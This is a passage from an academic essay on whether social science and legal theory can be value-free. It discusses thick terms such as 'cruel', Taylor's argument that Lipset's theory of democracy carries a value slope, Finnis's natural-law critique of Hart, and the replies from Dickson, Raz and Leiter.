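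A sociologist who studies evictions would have trouble finding a neutral substitute for "cruel." "Causing pain" is too broad, since dentists cause pain. "Causing pain for pleasure" is too narrow, since a landlord can cruelly put a sick tenant out in the snow just to save himself trouble. "Causing more pain than necessary" comes closer, but she then has to say what the pain is necessary for. The eviction may have been necessary for the landlord to get a higher rent. People who still call it cruel think a higher rent doesn't justify so much suffering, which is a value judgment.

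The American philosopher Hilary Putnam thinks all such attempts will fail. The Mises Review quotes the main passage from his *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004), where he says that nobody can state the "descriptive meaning" of "cruel" without using that word or a synonym. This doesn't settle the matter, because "game" is also hard to define, and nobody concludes that it expresses a value judgment.

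A stronger argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) lists as John McDowell's "disentangling argument", concerns new cases. The British philosopher Bernard Williams presents a version of it in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). If "cruel" were a description plus a hostile attitude, a person who had no idea why anyone minds cruelty could learn the description alone and use it to pick out the same acts as everyone else, including acts of a kind he had never met before. Suppose his teachers show him a beating, a taunt, and a parent who refuses for weeks to speak to a child. It is hard to name any outward feature that these share and that a surgeon's incision lacks. Unless he understands what people object to in them, he won't know whether a landlord who turns off the heating in January is also cruel. On this argument, there is therefore no separate description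 for him to learn.

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare points out that speakers can use a thick term without its usual evaluation, as when someone calls an act courageous but adds that she doesn't mean to recommend it. Hare grants that no single neutral word covers courageous acts, but he thinks people can describe those acts neutrally in other ways. The lack of such a word doesn't prove that a neutral description is impossible. However, speakers still need a thick term's ordinary standard to apply it to new cases. Someone who says "That was cruel, though I don't object to it" has already used that standard to decide that the act was cruel, before declining to condemn it.

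Simon Blackburn, another British philosopher who separates facts from attitudes, has a better answer. He accepts that the things a word covers may have nothing in common apart from the reaction they produce in people. Puns, pratfalls and impressions of politicians belong together only because people laugh at them. Someone without a sense of humour would struggle to predict which new jokes will get a laugh, but it doesn't follow that jokes have a property of funniness beyond their ordinary features and people's amusement. Cruelty may be similar, in that what the landlord did is one thing and how people respond to it is another, and neither is a mixture of fact and value.

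Blackburn's answer may save the fact–value distinction, but it doesn't give the sociologist a neutral word to replace "cruel". Williams is more helpful. He thinks an outsider can learn to use a community's thick terms by imagining how its members see things, without sharing their values. An atheist who lives in a devout village can learn which remarks the villagers will call blasphemous. If he writes that a remark was blasphemous in their eyes, he reports their value without endorsing it. The historian can likewise write that the guards became crueller by the prisoners' standards, or by those of most of her readers, and anyone who knows those standards can check whether she is right.

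Strauss would not accept this solution. If social scientists leave the classifying to the people they study, he says, they will have to count as art or religion whatever those people call by that name, and will fall for every deception. Weber held that a leader is charismatic if his followers regard him as such. In the English translation, Weber adds that he can't classify Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, with certainty, because Smith may have been a sophisticated swindler. Strauss takes this as evidence that no sociologist can avoid separating genuine prophets from false ones. But whether Smith was a swindler depends on whether he believed what he told his followers, which is a factual question. A sociologist can look for evidence in letters and testimony without deciding whether God spoke to Smith or whether Mormonism has been good for people.

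A sociologist could call an act cruel without evaluating it if disapproval were not part of the word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* treats it as an open question whether evaluation is inherent in thick terms like this one. Perhaps people who use the word merely tend to disapprove, in which case she could say that she doesn't mean to suggest disapproval. Rosenberg gives a reason to doubt that such disclaimers work. Economists define "rational" as maximising utility, or roughly, getting as much as possible of what one prefers. They say the definition implies no approval, but readers still hear praise in the word. Rosenberg calls this effect the word's "halo". Social scientists who invent new words to avoid it get accused of writing jargon.

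The favorable associations of "rational" come from readers' habits, however, and don't affect what an economist has shown. She could replace the word with a made-up one throughout a proof, and every step would still hold, because the proof relies only on her definition. If Putnam is right, no one could do the same with "cruel", because any neutral definition would pick out the wrong acts.

Thick terms also appear in explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example "People are starving because of the selfishness of others", which looks like an ordinary causal claim. Someone who wants to avoid the value judgment can say that the rich bought up the grain because they gave little weight to anyone else's interests. That is probably the cause the speaker meant, and a cynic who sees nothing wrong with selfishness could agree with it.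 So "selfish" seems easier to separate into description and evaluation than "cruel", at least in this sentence. Hare's success with "murdered" and Putnam's with "cruel" don't settle the question for every thick term, so social scientists have to test each word separately.

### Taylor's argument from explanatory frameworks

In *Neutrality in Political Science* (1967), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor makes a different argument, which does not depend on loaded words. He grants that many individual findings are neutral. For example, readers may welcome or regret French workers' tendency to vote Communist, but the fact alone gives them no reason to change their minds.

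Political scientists also want to explain such facts, so they need to know where to look. Some might explain McCarthyism, the American campaign against suspected Communists after the Second World War, by a struggle between Congress and the president. Others might point to a type of personality, or to newly rich people whom the eastern establishment excluded. Taylor uses the term "framework" for a theory that guides the search for explanations. A framework specifies the important ways political societies can differ and what kinds of things can cause what. In an orthodox Marxist framework, for instance, capitalist countries do not really differ in who holds power, even if their constitutions differ.

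Taylor's main example is *Political Man* (1959), in which the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset sets out the conditions for democracy. Lipset holds that rich and poor will always have conflicting interests. In a stable democracy they organise and compete for power, but they agree on enough for the losers to accept the result. If a society has no open conflict, he infers that some group is unable to compete. As Taylor reads him, this leaves three kinds of society:

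- Class conflict is so violent that only a despot can hold the society together.
- The society is peaceful because the poor lack the education or organisation to press their claims, and a minority runs it for its own benefit.
- The classes compete openly but peacefully, and people enjoy a good deal of liberty.

If Lipset is right, some well-known political ideals can't be achieved, including Rousseau's hope that citizens would agree on the common good without forming factions and Marx's expectation of a society without classes. On his theory, apparent harmony only means that somebody has lost the power to object. The theory also changes how one sees religion. A strict Marxist regards a church that unites rich and poor as an opiate because it delays the revolution. Lipset thinks no revolution could end class conflict, so in his view the church isn't hiding anything from the workers, and it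 helps to keep the conflict peaceful.

Weber could accept all of this, since he thought scientists could show that an aim is unattainable or that pursuing it will do damage. Taylor goes further and claims that Lipset's theory supports a value of its own. Anyone choosing between despotism, rule for the benefit of a few, and peaceful competition will find the choice easy. Lipset called it a "premise" of his book that democracy is the good society in operation. Taylor thinks "upshot" is a better word, because the judgment arises from Lipset's analysis. He says such a framework has a "value slope". It describes how societies can differ in ways that affect obvious human wants and needs, so it gives people who accept it a reason to prefer some societies to others.

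Critics may reply that a person can accept Lipset's account of how societies work and still prefer violence. Taylor's answer depends on the person's reasons. If he says that violence is better simply because it is violence, Taylor doubts that he understands the word "better". He may only mean that violence gives him a thrill. If he says that peaceful societies stagnate and then collapse, he has given a reason, but it contradicts Lipset's theory that peaceful democracies can last. If he says, as Harry Lime does in the film *The Third Man*, that violence produces great art, he can keep Lipset's theory, but he has only ranked art above peace, without denying that peace is good.

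Taylor says that the appeal to art overrides the value of peace, meaning it outweighs that value without denying it. An objection undermines a value if it denies that the thing has the feature that made it seem good, as when someone argues that peace leads to collapse and so to more violence. Taylor argues that nobody can undermine the values a framework supports without also changing the framework.

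A critic might still say that Taylor has assumed a view of what people need. Perhaps most people are happier following tradition and letting others think for them, in which case a stable oligarchy would be better than a democracy. Taylor answers that if this were true, the political theory would have to change too. If education and the loss of tradition make people miserable, they will look for certainty wherever they can find it, and democracies will be less stable than Lipset claims. People act on their needs and wants, so a theory that is badly wrong about these will also be wrong about politics.

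This is the weakest step in Taylor's argument, because unhappy people do not always cause political trouble. The citizens of a democracy might be lonelier than villagers under a squire, blame themselves for it, and go on voting as before. Lipset would then be right about what keeps democracies stable, even though democracy was worse for people than it had seemed. Taylor allows that some needs hardly affect politics, but he says that they can at most override the framework's values. This concedes more than he suggests, since enough private misery could outweigh everything in democracy's favour. How often misery affects politics is an empirical question, and Taylor offers no evidence about it. His argument also applies poorly to young children, whose needs matter a great deal but who do not vote or rebel.

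Hare would make the more basic objection that "Democracy is good" does not follow logically from "Democracy meets people's needs" unless one adds that what meets people's needs is good, and a person could reject that premise. Taylor accepts this point about logic (the is–ought gap) but denies that deduction is the only way to support a value judgment. He imagines a man who says it would be bad to make medical care available to more people. If the man is worried about overpopulation, we understand him. If his only reason is that too many people would be dressed in white, we begin to suspect that he is expressing a dislike of doctors rather than judging anything to be bad. Taylor concludes that people who call something good must have reasons that relate to what human beings need, want or seek. Meeting a need therefore always counts in a thing's favour, though other facts may count for more.

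This account of "good" may be too narrow. We can at least understand someone who thinks that an uninhabited wilderness is good, and would be good even if no human ever took an interest in it. But Taylor's argument about politics depends only on the claim that human needs always count for something, which few people would seriously deny.

Lipset openly admired democracy, so Taylor also looks at Harold Lasswell, a political scientist who insisted on neutrality. Lasswell and the philosopher Abraham Kaplan say that their book *Power and Society* contains only empirical statements and no political doctrine. Yet they classify a government as "juridical" if it decides by specified rules and "tyrannical" if it decides arbitrarily. They also distinguish governments that benefit everyone impartially from those that benefit a restricted class. Taylor says that readers who accept these contrasts can't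 help concluding that democracy is better. Lasswell had said that there could be a "policy science of tyranny" as well as one of democracy. Taylor replies that there could also be a medical science of producing disease, but its practitioners would need a special justification that doctors don't need.

Taylor denies that the wording of *Power and Society* is what makes it favour democracy, but he is only partly right. "Tyrannical" and "arbitrary" are thick terms, and Taylor remarks that anyone defending rule outside the law, as Plato did, would never accept the word "arbitrary". Lipset's theory is a better example because it favours democracy even when stated in plain words. Suppose it said only that the poor in one country have no organisation and receive little, while those in another can vote and receive more. Most readers would still think the country with voters better, other things being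 equal.

Even if Taylor is right that the results of social science support some values over others, social scientists can still follow the value-free ideal, which concerns how they establish those results. A political scientist who disliked democracy could honestly test Lipset's claims about class, find them true, and realise that his case against democracy was weaker than he had thought. Taylor thinks researchers can make every effort to avoid bias, but he admits that avoiding it is hard because their findings bear on their own values. If a theory supports democracy, for example, democrats have a motive to accept it before there is enough evidence.

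### What each argument would establish

If Strauss is right, many words historians and sociologists ordinarily use are evaluative. A follower of Weber can agree and look for neutral ones. If Putnam and Williams are right about new cases, some words have no neutral equivalent, and he has to choose between using them himself and reporting how other people use them. If Taylor is right, careful wording is not enough, because a theory in neutral language can still give people reasons to prefer some political systems to others.

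A person could accept any one of these conclusions and reject the rest. For example, someone who believes that every thick term divides into a description and an attitude can still agree with Taylor about Lipset. And someone who thinks that "cruel" has no neutral equivalent can still hold that Lipset's theory gives no reason to favor or oppose democracy, as long as the theory contains no words like "cruel".

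## Finnis's argument that describing law requires judging what makes it reasonable

John Finnis makes an argument about theories of law that is similar to Taylor's about theories of politics. His main opponent is H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher who published *The Concept of Law* in 1961. Hart wanted to explain what law is in general, not just in England, without praising or condemning it. In a *Postscript* to the book's second edition, he called his account "morally neutral". Lacey (2006), in *Analytical jurisprudence versus descriptive sociology revisited*, discusses Hart's claim that the book could count as descriptive sociology as well as an analysis of legal ideas.

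Hart thought a neutral theorist should describe more than outward behaviour. An observer at a crossroads might record that cars usually stop when the light turns red, and predict that they will do so again. But he would miss that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and criticise anyone who drives through it. Hart calls this attitude the internal point of view, the standpoint of people who use rules to guide their own conduct and to judge other people's. Finnis (2007) explains in *On Hart's Ways* that Hart used it against "realists", who reduce law to predictions of what courts will do. A judge who sentences a thief treats the rule against theft as his reason for the sentence, not as a forecast of his own behaviour.

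Hart thought a theorist could describe this point of view without adopting it, and Weber would not have objected.

In rough outline, Hart's theory begins with an imagined village whose only rules impose duties, such as rules against violence, theft and fraud. Villagers who disagree about what the rules are have no agreed way to find out. They can't deliberately change a rule, and nobody has authority to decide whether someone has broken one. Hart calls these gaps defects. They are remedied by what he calls secondary rules, which specify how to recognise valid rules, how to change them and who settles disputes. For Hart, a society that has both kinds of rule has a legal system.

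### Why a general theory of law has to choose its concepts

Finnis answered Hart in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). Murphy (2003), in *Natural Law Jurisprudence*, dates the modern revival of natural law theory in legal philosophy from that book. Natural law theorists hold that reason can identify what is good for human beings and what justice requires, and that this explains why people need law. Finnis (2012), in *Response*, says he wrote the book's first chapter because he believed that Weber had influenced Hart, and that neither Strauss nor the political philosopher Eric Voegelin had managed "a clear, tight, and adequate critique" of Weber.

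The chapter starts from Weber and Hart's shared premise that nobody can fully understand a human practice without knowing what the people involved take its point to be. If one man hands another a hundred pounds, the money could be rent, a gift or a bribe, depending on what they think they are doing. But people have had very different ideas about the point of law, and the Greek *nomos* and the Latin *ius* each cover things that the English "law" does not. A theorist could list these ideas, but would still need a principle for deciding which to include. Finnis thinks a general theory should offer more than a collection of definitions and local histories.

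Finnis complains that earlier theorists hardly noticed the problem. John Austin, a nineteenth-century English jurist, defined law as the commands of a political superior whom people habitually obey, and seems to have chosen these terms because they were few and simple. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen asked what the social order of a tribe under a despot has in common with the constitution of the Swiss republic, given that people call both "law". He answered that both use the threat of force to get people to behave as desired. Finnis asks who uses the word this way, since the despot and his subjects may not distinguish law from whatever the despot wants. In his view, Kelsen let some unnamed speaker's use of a word determine his whole theory.

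Endicott (2002), in *How to Speak the Truth*, explains why it would not be enough to find out how most people use the word "law". People apply words such as "law" and "friend" for particular purposes, and a theorist who recorded their usage but ignored those purposes could make no sense of it. Endicott disagrees with Finnis on a smaller point. Finnis had suggested that a more accurate title for Hart's book would have been "A New and Improved Concept of Law", because Hart never shows that any community has a single concept of law for him to describe. Endicott replies that English speakers do share one, since they can all tell the law of a state from a law of physics. He is right, but sharing this concept isn't enough to know which features of a state's law matter most.

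A theorist could also do what Hammersley recommends for poverty and state a definition. She might define law as rules that an organised group enforces by threats, and then report which societies have it. Finnis can't say that this is impossible, because Austin did something close to it. Instead, Finnis objects that such definitions explain too little. Austin's definition, for example, excludes constitutional law. Most lawyers would agree that this is a bad result, but that judgment requires some view of what a theory of law ought to explain.

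### From law's purpose to its central case

Finnis thinks Hart improved on Austin and Kelsen by asking what different legal rules are for. Kelsen had treated the rules that let people make contracts as mere fragments of rules that impose duties. Hart objected that this hides what the rules do for the people who use them. Finnis (2003), in *Law and What I Truly Should Decide*, points out that the only fact Hart found that Kelsen had missed was that people have good reason to want such powers, which Hart called "a huge and distinctive amenity".

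Later writers added other features. Hart's former student Joseph Raz stressed that the rules that guide citizens also bind the courts, unlike a system in which officials settle each dispute as they think best. He thought even a society of angels would need law to coordinate its members and resolve their disputes, though it would not need punishments. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller stressed that officials must apply the rules they have announced. Finnis observes that these writers knew the same facts about law but described it differently because they disagreed about which facts were important.

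A theorist who treats such features as important must account for legal systems that lack them. Finnis borrows a solution from Aristotle's discussion of friendship. People may value a friend for himself, because he is useful, or because he is good company. Aristotle thought the first was the primary form of friendship and the others counted as friendship because they resembled it. A definition that covered every friend, including business contacts, would have to leave out what is best about the closest friendships. So Finnis recommends that theorists describe the central case, the fullest instance of a kind, in as much detail as it deserves, and then explain other instances by how they resemble it and where they fall short. He treats Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Russia, for example, as peripheral cases of constitutional government.

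The central case doesn't have to be common. Finnis gives the example of a doctor who says "You need medicine" and means something that cures. She can mean this without believing that most of what people have taken as medicine throughout history did any good.

Describing law through a central case doesn't by itself favour good law. A revolutionary who thinks that rulers use law to keep the poor subordinate could choose a harsh vagrancy act as his central case, and describe an impartial court as a disguised or imperfect version of the same thing. To rule this out, Finnis needs an argument about whose view of law's purpose the theorist should adopt.

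### Where Finnis thinks Hart stops too early

Hart adopts the viewpoint of people who accept the rules as guides. Finnis agrees with this step but thinks these people are too mixed a group. Hart says they may accept the law because they calculate that it serves their long-term interests, care about others, inherited the attitude, or want to do what everyone else does. Raz even includes an anarchist who, unlike Weber's, has to apply the law as a judge and not just state it correctly. He usually applies it so that he can disobey it on the few occasions when that will do most to undermine it.

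Hart had separated people who use rules as guides from people who merely fear punishment. Finnis sees no good reason not to draw further distinctions within the first group. Neither the anarchist nor his colleagues would call his attitude a model of how judges should think, and a theorist who cares about the distinctions that participants draw should care about this one. Finnis also argues that people who merely follow custom can keep a legal system going but would never create one, because they aren't trying to remedy the defects of life without it. The people who create law think it is very important, and perhaps required by justice, for their society to have settled rules instead of custom or official whim. They regard a legal duty as a moral duty unless something defeats it. Finnis calls their viewpoint the central case of the internal point of view, and says the other attitudes are diluted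 versions of it or depend on it.

People who take law morally seriously still disagree about what it should be like. One reformer might want rules that bind officials as well as citizens, while another sincerely believes that officials should ignore the rules when they deal with enemies of the nation. A theorist's central case of law would depend on which reformer he followed. Finnis says the theorist should use the viewpoint of people who really are reasonable, meaning consistent, attentive to every aspect of human well-being, and aware of why institutions fail. The theorist can't identify these people without deciding for himself what it is reasonable to do, so Finnis concludes that the theorist's own evaluations are "an indispensable and decisive component" in forming concepts to describe law.

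The argument about the anarchist judge is sound, but it shows only that a theory should distinguish him from a sincere judge, not that the sincere judge is the standard for understanding both. Finnis's claim about who creates law is historical, but he offers no historical evidence for it. Merchants might set up a court because reliable contracts make them richer, and a king might write down his rules to make taxes easier to collect.

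Finnis is more persuasive when he says that some attitudes to law depend on others. Nobody would bother to bribe a judge if people didn't generally treat his rulings as binding. But the bribe works as long as people believe they ought to obey the court, even if they are wrong. A theorist could therefore accept every step of the argument except the last and still only report other people's values. In the last step, Finnis requires him to endorse some of them.

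The American philosopher Brian Leiter calls this step a non sequitur. In the passage Finnis quotes, Leiter calls it banal that evaluations influence which concepts any researcher uses, and denies that a legal theorist therefore has to decide what practical reasonableness requires. Finnis replies that he never argued from a general truth about science. Law differs from the things physicists study because people create it for reasons. A theorist who claims that his concept of law is better than its rivals therefore has to show that it makes better sense of law as something there is reason to have.

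This is a fair answer to the charge that Finnis relies on a truism, but it doesn't explain why the theorist needs reasons that are actually good rather than just reasons people have had. Finnis gets some help from Leiter, who concludes that theorists who describe "our" concept by how often people use it can reach only "ethnographically relative results". If that is right, a purely descriptive method won't produce the general theory that Hart wanted.

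### Evaluations in Hart's own theory

Finnis finds his best evidence in Hart's own book. Hart says that a society without secondary rules has defects, and he compares the introduction of rules that confer powers to the invention of the wheel. Finnis argues that calling something a defect presupposes some good that it damages. If people only suppose the thing to be good, the defect is only supposed too, and Hart wrote of defects without that qualification.

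Hart also held that the legal system of a modern state must include sanctions. Without them, he argued, it would be foolish to obey, because those who obeyed voluntarily would be at the mercy of those who didn't. He rested the claim on this argument rather than on the meaning of "law" or on what most systems happen to include. He tried to rely on as few values as possible in such arguments, and identified only survival. Finnis replies that survival may explain why a society needs rules against violence, but it hardly explains why a society needs the procedures for changing rules that are central to Hart's theory.

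A defender of Hart could treat "defect" as Nagel treats "inefficient". The villagers want to know what the rules are but can't find out. Even an enemy who wanted the village to fall apart could agree that its arrangements frustrate the villagers' wish. This makes the word neutral, but it leaves Hart with a harder problem, because he claims to describe law everywhere and not everyone wants what these villagers want.

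Finnis imagines a regime that deliberately issues contradictory laws so that its officials can punish anyone they choose for breaking one or the other. It might even have a secret law on how they should choose. The regime would see no defect in this. Most legal theorists would still say that law has to give coherent guidance and that people must be able to find out what it is. Finnis thinks their only good ground for saying so is that people have reason to want law of that kind.

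Late in his career, Kelsen decided that a theory without any evaluation must allow contradictory legal rules to coexist, each equally valid. His position is consistent, and it shows that a value-free general theory is possible for someone willing to accept such contradictions. According to Finnis, most theorists who want to be neutral are unwilling to accept them.

### What Finnis concedes about particular societies

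Finnis's argument does not apply to most of what historians do. He says one can in principle describe "with complete value-freedom" the concerns, conduct, institutions and vocabulary of any number of people. In *On Hart's Ways* he calls it sheer folly for a general, a detective or a historian to mix his own values into his understanding of other people's. He also accepts that general social science is value-free in one sense, since theorists should not deduce their descriptions from their values or use those descriptions to defend their politics and assign praise and blame.

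General accounts of institutions are the only exception. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Finnis says that the standard for choosing concepts in these accounts is ultimately the one the theorist would use for similar practical problems in his own life.

Suppose a sociologist reports what landlords, tenants and bailiffs think eviction law is for. Finnis agrees that her report can be value-free, whether it covers one town or forty. He sees a problem when she tries to say what eviction law is. Some of the towns have published rules and a court, while in others the mayor's friends decide who has to leave. She must decide whether the second group of towns has eviction law, a poor version of it, or none.

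The two projects are not sharply distinct, however. She might report that twenty-five of the towns have a court with power to refuse an eviction and that evictions are rarer there. She can make this general finding without thinking that courts are good. Finnis could say that it belongs with the local histories and is not yet a theory of an institution. But much social science consists of comparisons like this, so his argument applies to less of the field than his references to "descriptive social science" suggest.

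### Weber's three types of authority

Finnis thinks Weber also relied on a central case. Weber's ideal types of domination distinguish three reasons people accept a ruler's authority. Under traditional authority, they obey because of long-standing custom. Under charismatic authority, they believe the leader has extraordinary gifts. Under rational authority, which is also legal and bureaucratic, they obey officials who act under general rules. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Finnis says that Weber describes the first two almost entirely by how they differ from the third, and that he didn't need to explain what was rational about the third because he and his readers could recognise it from their own knowledge of what is good for people. In *Response*, Finnis adds that Weber admitted people can't reasonably regard legal-rational government as legitimate without the kind of ethical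 thought he called natural law.

Even if Finnis is right about how Weber explains his types, describing things by contrast with a standard doesn't imply that the standard is better. A guidebook can give foreign prices in pounds without implying that sterling is the best currency. Weber compared a statesman's decisions with those of a perfectly rational person to help explain them, and he could use rational authority in the same way. An admirer of charismatic leaders could sort governments into the same three types. Finnis can still ask why Weber measured the other types against rational authority rather than charisma. Weber could answer that he and his readers lived under bureaucracies and wanted to understand them. His choice would then be a matter of value relevance, not a judgment that bureaucracy is reasonable.

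### Why Finnis wants the valuations in the open

Finnis believes that legal theorists make value judgments no matter what they say about their method, so they should make them openly. He accuses the legal positivists, including Austin, Kelsen, Hart and Raz, of bringing in value judgments "under the counter", where nobody could criticise them. Aristotle, by contrast, told his readers which kinds of government he thought good and why, and Finnis regards this as the practice of the natural law tradition. Myrdal also wanted researchers to state their values, but as assumptions of a study, whereas Finnis expects theorists to defend theirs as true.

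This approach risks letting each theorist build his own prejudices into his concept of law. Finnis accepts that nobody can avoid judgments of importance, but he thinks knowledge of other societies can improve them. For example, a theorist who assumes that law has to be written down might study a village where everyone knows the customs and disputes end quickly. He might then decide that what matters is whether people can find out the rules, and revise his concept. Endicott adds that other theorists can understand such judgments and accept or reject them, so a theory that rests on them is not just a private invention.

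This makes debate possible but doesn't guarantee agreement. Two well-informed theorists who disagree about what is good for people may arrive at different central cases. For law the difference may be small, since almost anyone can see a reason to want public rules that officials obey. It would probably be much larger for an institution such as marriage.

### Whether wicked law would fall to another discipline

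Hart objected that if theorists treat only morally acceptable law as law, they will have to leave wicked law to another discipline. Suppose a parliament follows the correct procedure and passes a statute that lets officials evict members of a religious minority without notice and forbids the courts to hear their complaints. If officials enforce the statute, a theory of law that ignored it would be a bad one.

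Finnis says that natural law theorists don't ignore the unjust statute. They agree with any competent lawyer that it is valid under the legal system's rules, but they say it is not law in the full sense because it is too unjust to give anyone a moral duty to obey. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Finnis compares the old saying that an unjust law is not a law with the remark that an invalid argument is no argument. Logicians can accept that remark and still study fallacies. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whom Finnis follows, usually wrote more carefully that an unjust law is not law without qualification. Finnis thinks this means essentially the same as Hart's view that such statutes are law but too wicked to apply or obey.

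When Finnis defended the saying in a lecture, Raz asked why law should be like an argument and not like a novel, which is still a novel even if it is bad. Finnis answered that law, like arguments and medicines, has one governing purpose, whereas novels can have incompatible purposes. This answer depends on his account of what law is for, so the comparison with arguments can't support that account.

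Finnis also applies his theory to wicked law. Where the things that make law worth having are missing or abused, he says, the theorist should above all describe how. He says that Hitler and Stalin exploited the prestige of earlier and better legal orders. A historian could ask whether something similar happened with the eviction statute. If bailiffs with doubts carried out evictions because parliament had passed the statute in the usual way, their respect for ordinary law helped make the persecution possible. She could establish this from letters and testimony without calling the statute wicked.

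Hart's objection therefore fails, since Finnis gives wicked law a place in the same theory. But calling the statute a diluted form of law may still mislead people about how it works. A tyranny may publish its laws and apply them exactly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Finnis doubts that tyrants need to do so, because rulers who keep to their own rules limit their own power. That may often be true, but the parliament in this example gave up nothing by being clear, since a more precise definition of who had to leave let officials empty the houses faster.

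## Replies from Hart, Raz and Dickson: evaluation without moral judgment

Hart, Raz and Julie Dickson, an Oxford legal philosopher who studied under Raz, agree with Finnis that legal theorists have to judge which features of law are important. But they deny that theorists also have to judge whether law is morally good. Calling a feature important is a value judgment, because it implies that a theory that explains the feature is better than one that leaves it out. But it need not be a moral judgment, since a feature can be important even if it does only harm.

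In *Descriptive Legal Theory*, Dickson doubts that any legal theorist believes in a wholly value-free theory. She cites Hart's 1987 comment that a theorist relies on judgments of importance, often controversial ones, and so can't be "neutral between all values". When Hart called his theory morally neutral, he meant only that it did not try to justify or commend law.

### Hart's reply to Dworkin

Hart defended this neutrality in the *Postscript* of 1994, which came from a manuscript he left unfinished at his death (Stavropoulos 2017, *The Debate That Never Was*). Much of the *Postscript* answers the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued in *Law's Empire* (1986) that saying what the law is means showing it in its best light.

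Suppose a statute says that landlords must give tenants two months' notice, and a landlord evicts the lodger in his spare room without notice. Judges may agree about the statute's wording and every earlier ruling, yet disagree about whether a lodger counts as a tenant. Dworkin thought that no further historical fact would settle this. In his view, the judges have to find the principles that fit the settled law and give it the best moral justification, and the lodger's rights follow from those principles. He applied this to theorists as well as judges, and called jurisprudence "the general part of adjudication".

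Hart replied that he and Dworkin were doing different jobs, and that a theorist can report how judges see the law without sharing their view. "Description may still be description," he wrote, "even when what is described is an evaluation." Even if every judge believed that the law's use of force was morally justified, or settled unclear cases as Dworkin recommends, the theorist could record this as a fact about judges.

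This is a good reply as far as general theory goes. A critic of the judges' principles could read their rulings and confirm that the judges decide unclear cases by looking for the best justification of earlier ones. But the reply doesn't help someone who wants to say whether the lodger had a right to notice. That person can report that three judges think so and two do not but, if Dworkin is right, can't add that the three are correct without making a moral judgment.

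Dworkin's challenge is therefore strongest against value-free statements of what a particular legal system requires, which are his main target. Finnis's challenge is weakest there, because he objects only to value-free general theories. According to Hart, Dworkin eventually conceded that general descriptive theories have a place, but warned that they often depend on what legal statements mean. Dworkin thought only an interpretive theory could explain that meaning. Hart found the warning perplexing. He said that if judges give legal statements their meaning by making moral judgments, a theorist can record that too.

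Dworkin also tried to recast Hart's theory as a moral one. He suggested that Hart's view is attractive because, if law depends on plain facts that anyone can look up, people have fair warning before the state uses force against them. Hart answered that fair warning would be a merit of law but not its purpose. He rejected Dworkin's assumption that the purpose of law is to justify coercion, and thought it futile to look for any purpose more specific than guiding conduct and providing standards for criticising it. But his theory relies to some extent on even this modest purpose, because without it he would have less reason to call it a defect when villagers can't find out what the rules are.

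### Dickson's two kinds of evaluation

In *Evaluation and Legal Theory* (2001), Dickson distinguishes between directly and indirectly evaluative claims. A theorist makes a directly evaluative claim by calling something good or right, as in "Obedience to law is good". A theorist makes an indirectly evaluative claim by calling a feature of law important, which doesn't imply that the feature is good or bad. Like Nagel's characterizing judgments, indirectly evaluative claims don't require a researcher to approve or disapprove of a practice.

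Pojanowski's *Reevaluating Legal Theory* retells Dickson's analogy of an agnostic who wants to understand the Catholic mass. The agnostic has to see that kneeling and the Eucharist matter to the worshippers, and that their children's squirming does not. He can learn this without becoming a Catholic, and he may like the mass less as he learns more about it.

The comparison supports Dickson's distinction but makes the theorist's task look too easy. Catholics largely agree about which parts of a mass matter, but a landlord, a bailiff and a tenant may have very different ideas of what matters about an eviction order. The tenant also can't opt out, as someone who dislikes the mass can. Dickson knows that theorists have to assess people's understanding of law and not just record it, but she thinks they must remain sensitive to what those people already consider important. She follows Raz, who says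 that "law", unlike "electron", is a concept people use to understand themselves, so theorists are not free to adopt whichever concept they find most fruitful.

Other legal positivists hold similar views. Wilfrid Waluchow describes his approach as "value-relevant, descriptive-explanatory" theory. He thinks a theorist can see that law's use of force is important, and that it bears on any later moral assessment of law, without knowing whether that force is justified. This is close to Weber's idea of value relevance.

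Leiter thinks Dickson concedes too much. On Pojanowski's account, Leiter argues that her indirect evaluation isn't evaluation in any interesting sense, because it involves only the values scientists use to compare theories, such as simplicity and explanatory power. Dickson had called such values "banal" because every theory aims at them, and thought that a theory of law also needed judgments of importance. In *Beyond the Hart/Dworkin Debate*, Leiter (2005) assumes that jurisprudence is descriptive and worries more about using philosophers' intuitions as evidence of what law is.

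Simplicity and explanatory power would be enough to choose between theories of law if theorists already agreed on what to explain. Austin's theory is simpler than Hart's, and Hart's explains more only to someone who wants to know why judges treat rules as reasons, and not merely when people can expect punishment. Leiter can say that the people who live under law determine what needs explaining, since he agrees that they use the concept of law to make sense of their own practices. But Dickson says nearly the same, so they would then differ mainly over whether to call the theorist's choice of what to explain an evaluation.

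Dickson and Leiter disagree more seriously about what a theorist can hope to find. Dickson looks for essential properties, which law must have always and everywhere. Leiter thinks law has none because, unlike gold or water, it is a human product whose purposes change.

### How Raz avoids saying that law is good

Dickson offers Raz's work as an example of a theory that needs only indirect evaluation. Raz holds that every legal system claims legitimate authority over the people it governs. Officials make this claim on the law's behalf when they tell people they have a duty to comply, not merely that they will suffer if they refuse.

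Raz concludes from this claim that people must be able to identify the law from social sources, such as statutes and court rulings, without moral argument. An authority asks people to follow its directive instead of their own judgment. Suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree about how much notice is fair, and a statute requires two months. Both are supposed to follow the statute instead of arguing about fairness, but they can do so only if they can find out what it requires without first deciding what is fair. When the social sources leave a dispute unsettled, Raz thinks the judge has to make new law and needs moral sensitivity to do it well.

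None of these steps requires the theorist to approve of law. Raz, as Gavison explains in *Natural Law, Positivism, and the Limits of Jurisprudence*, denies that people have a general moral obligation to obey it. He compares a legal system with clear, stable rules to a sharp knife, which cuts better whatever its owner wants to cut.

Raz says that law serves the function of providing public standards that people can't escape by disputing their merits. Gavison observes that writers who want to justify law often mention the same function. But a dictator may need public standards as much as an elected government does, so a theorist can describe the function without praising it.

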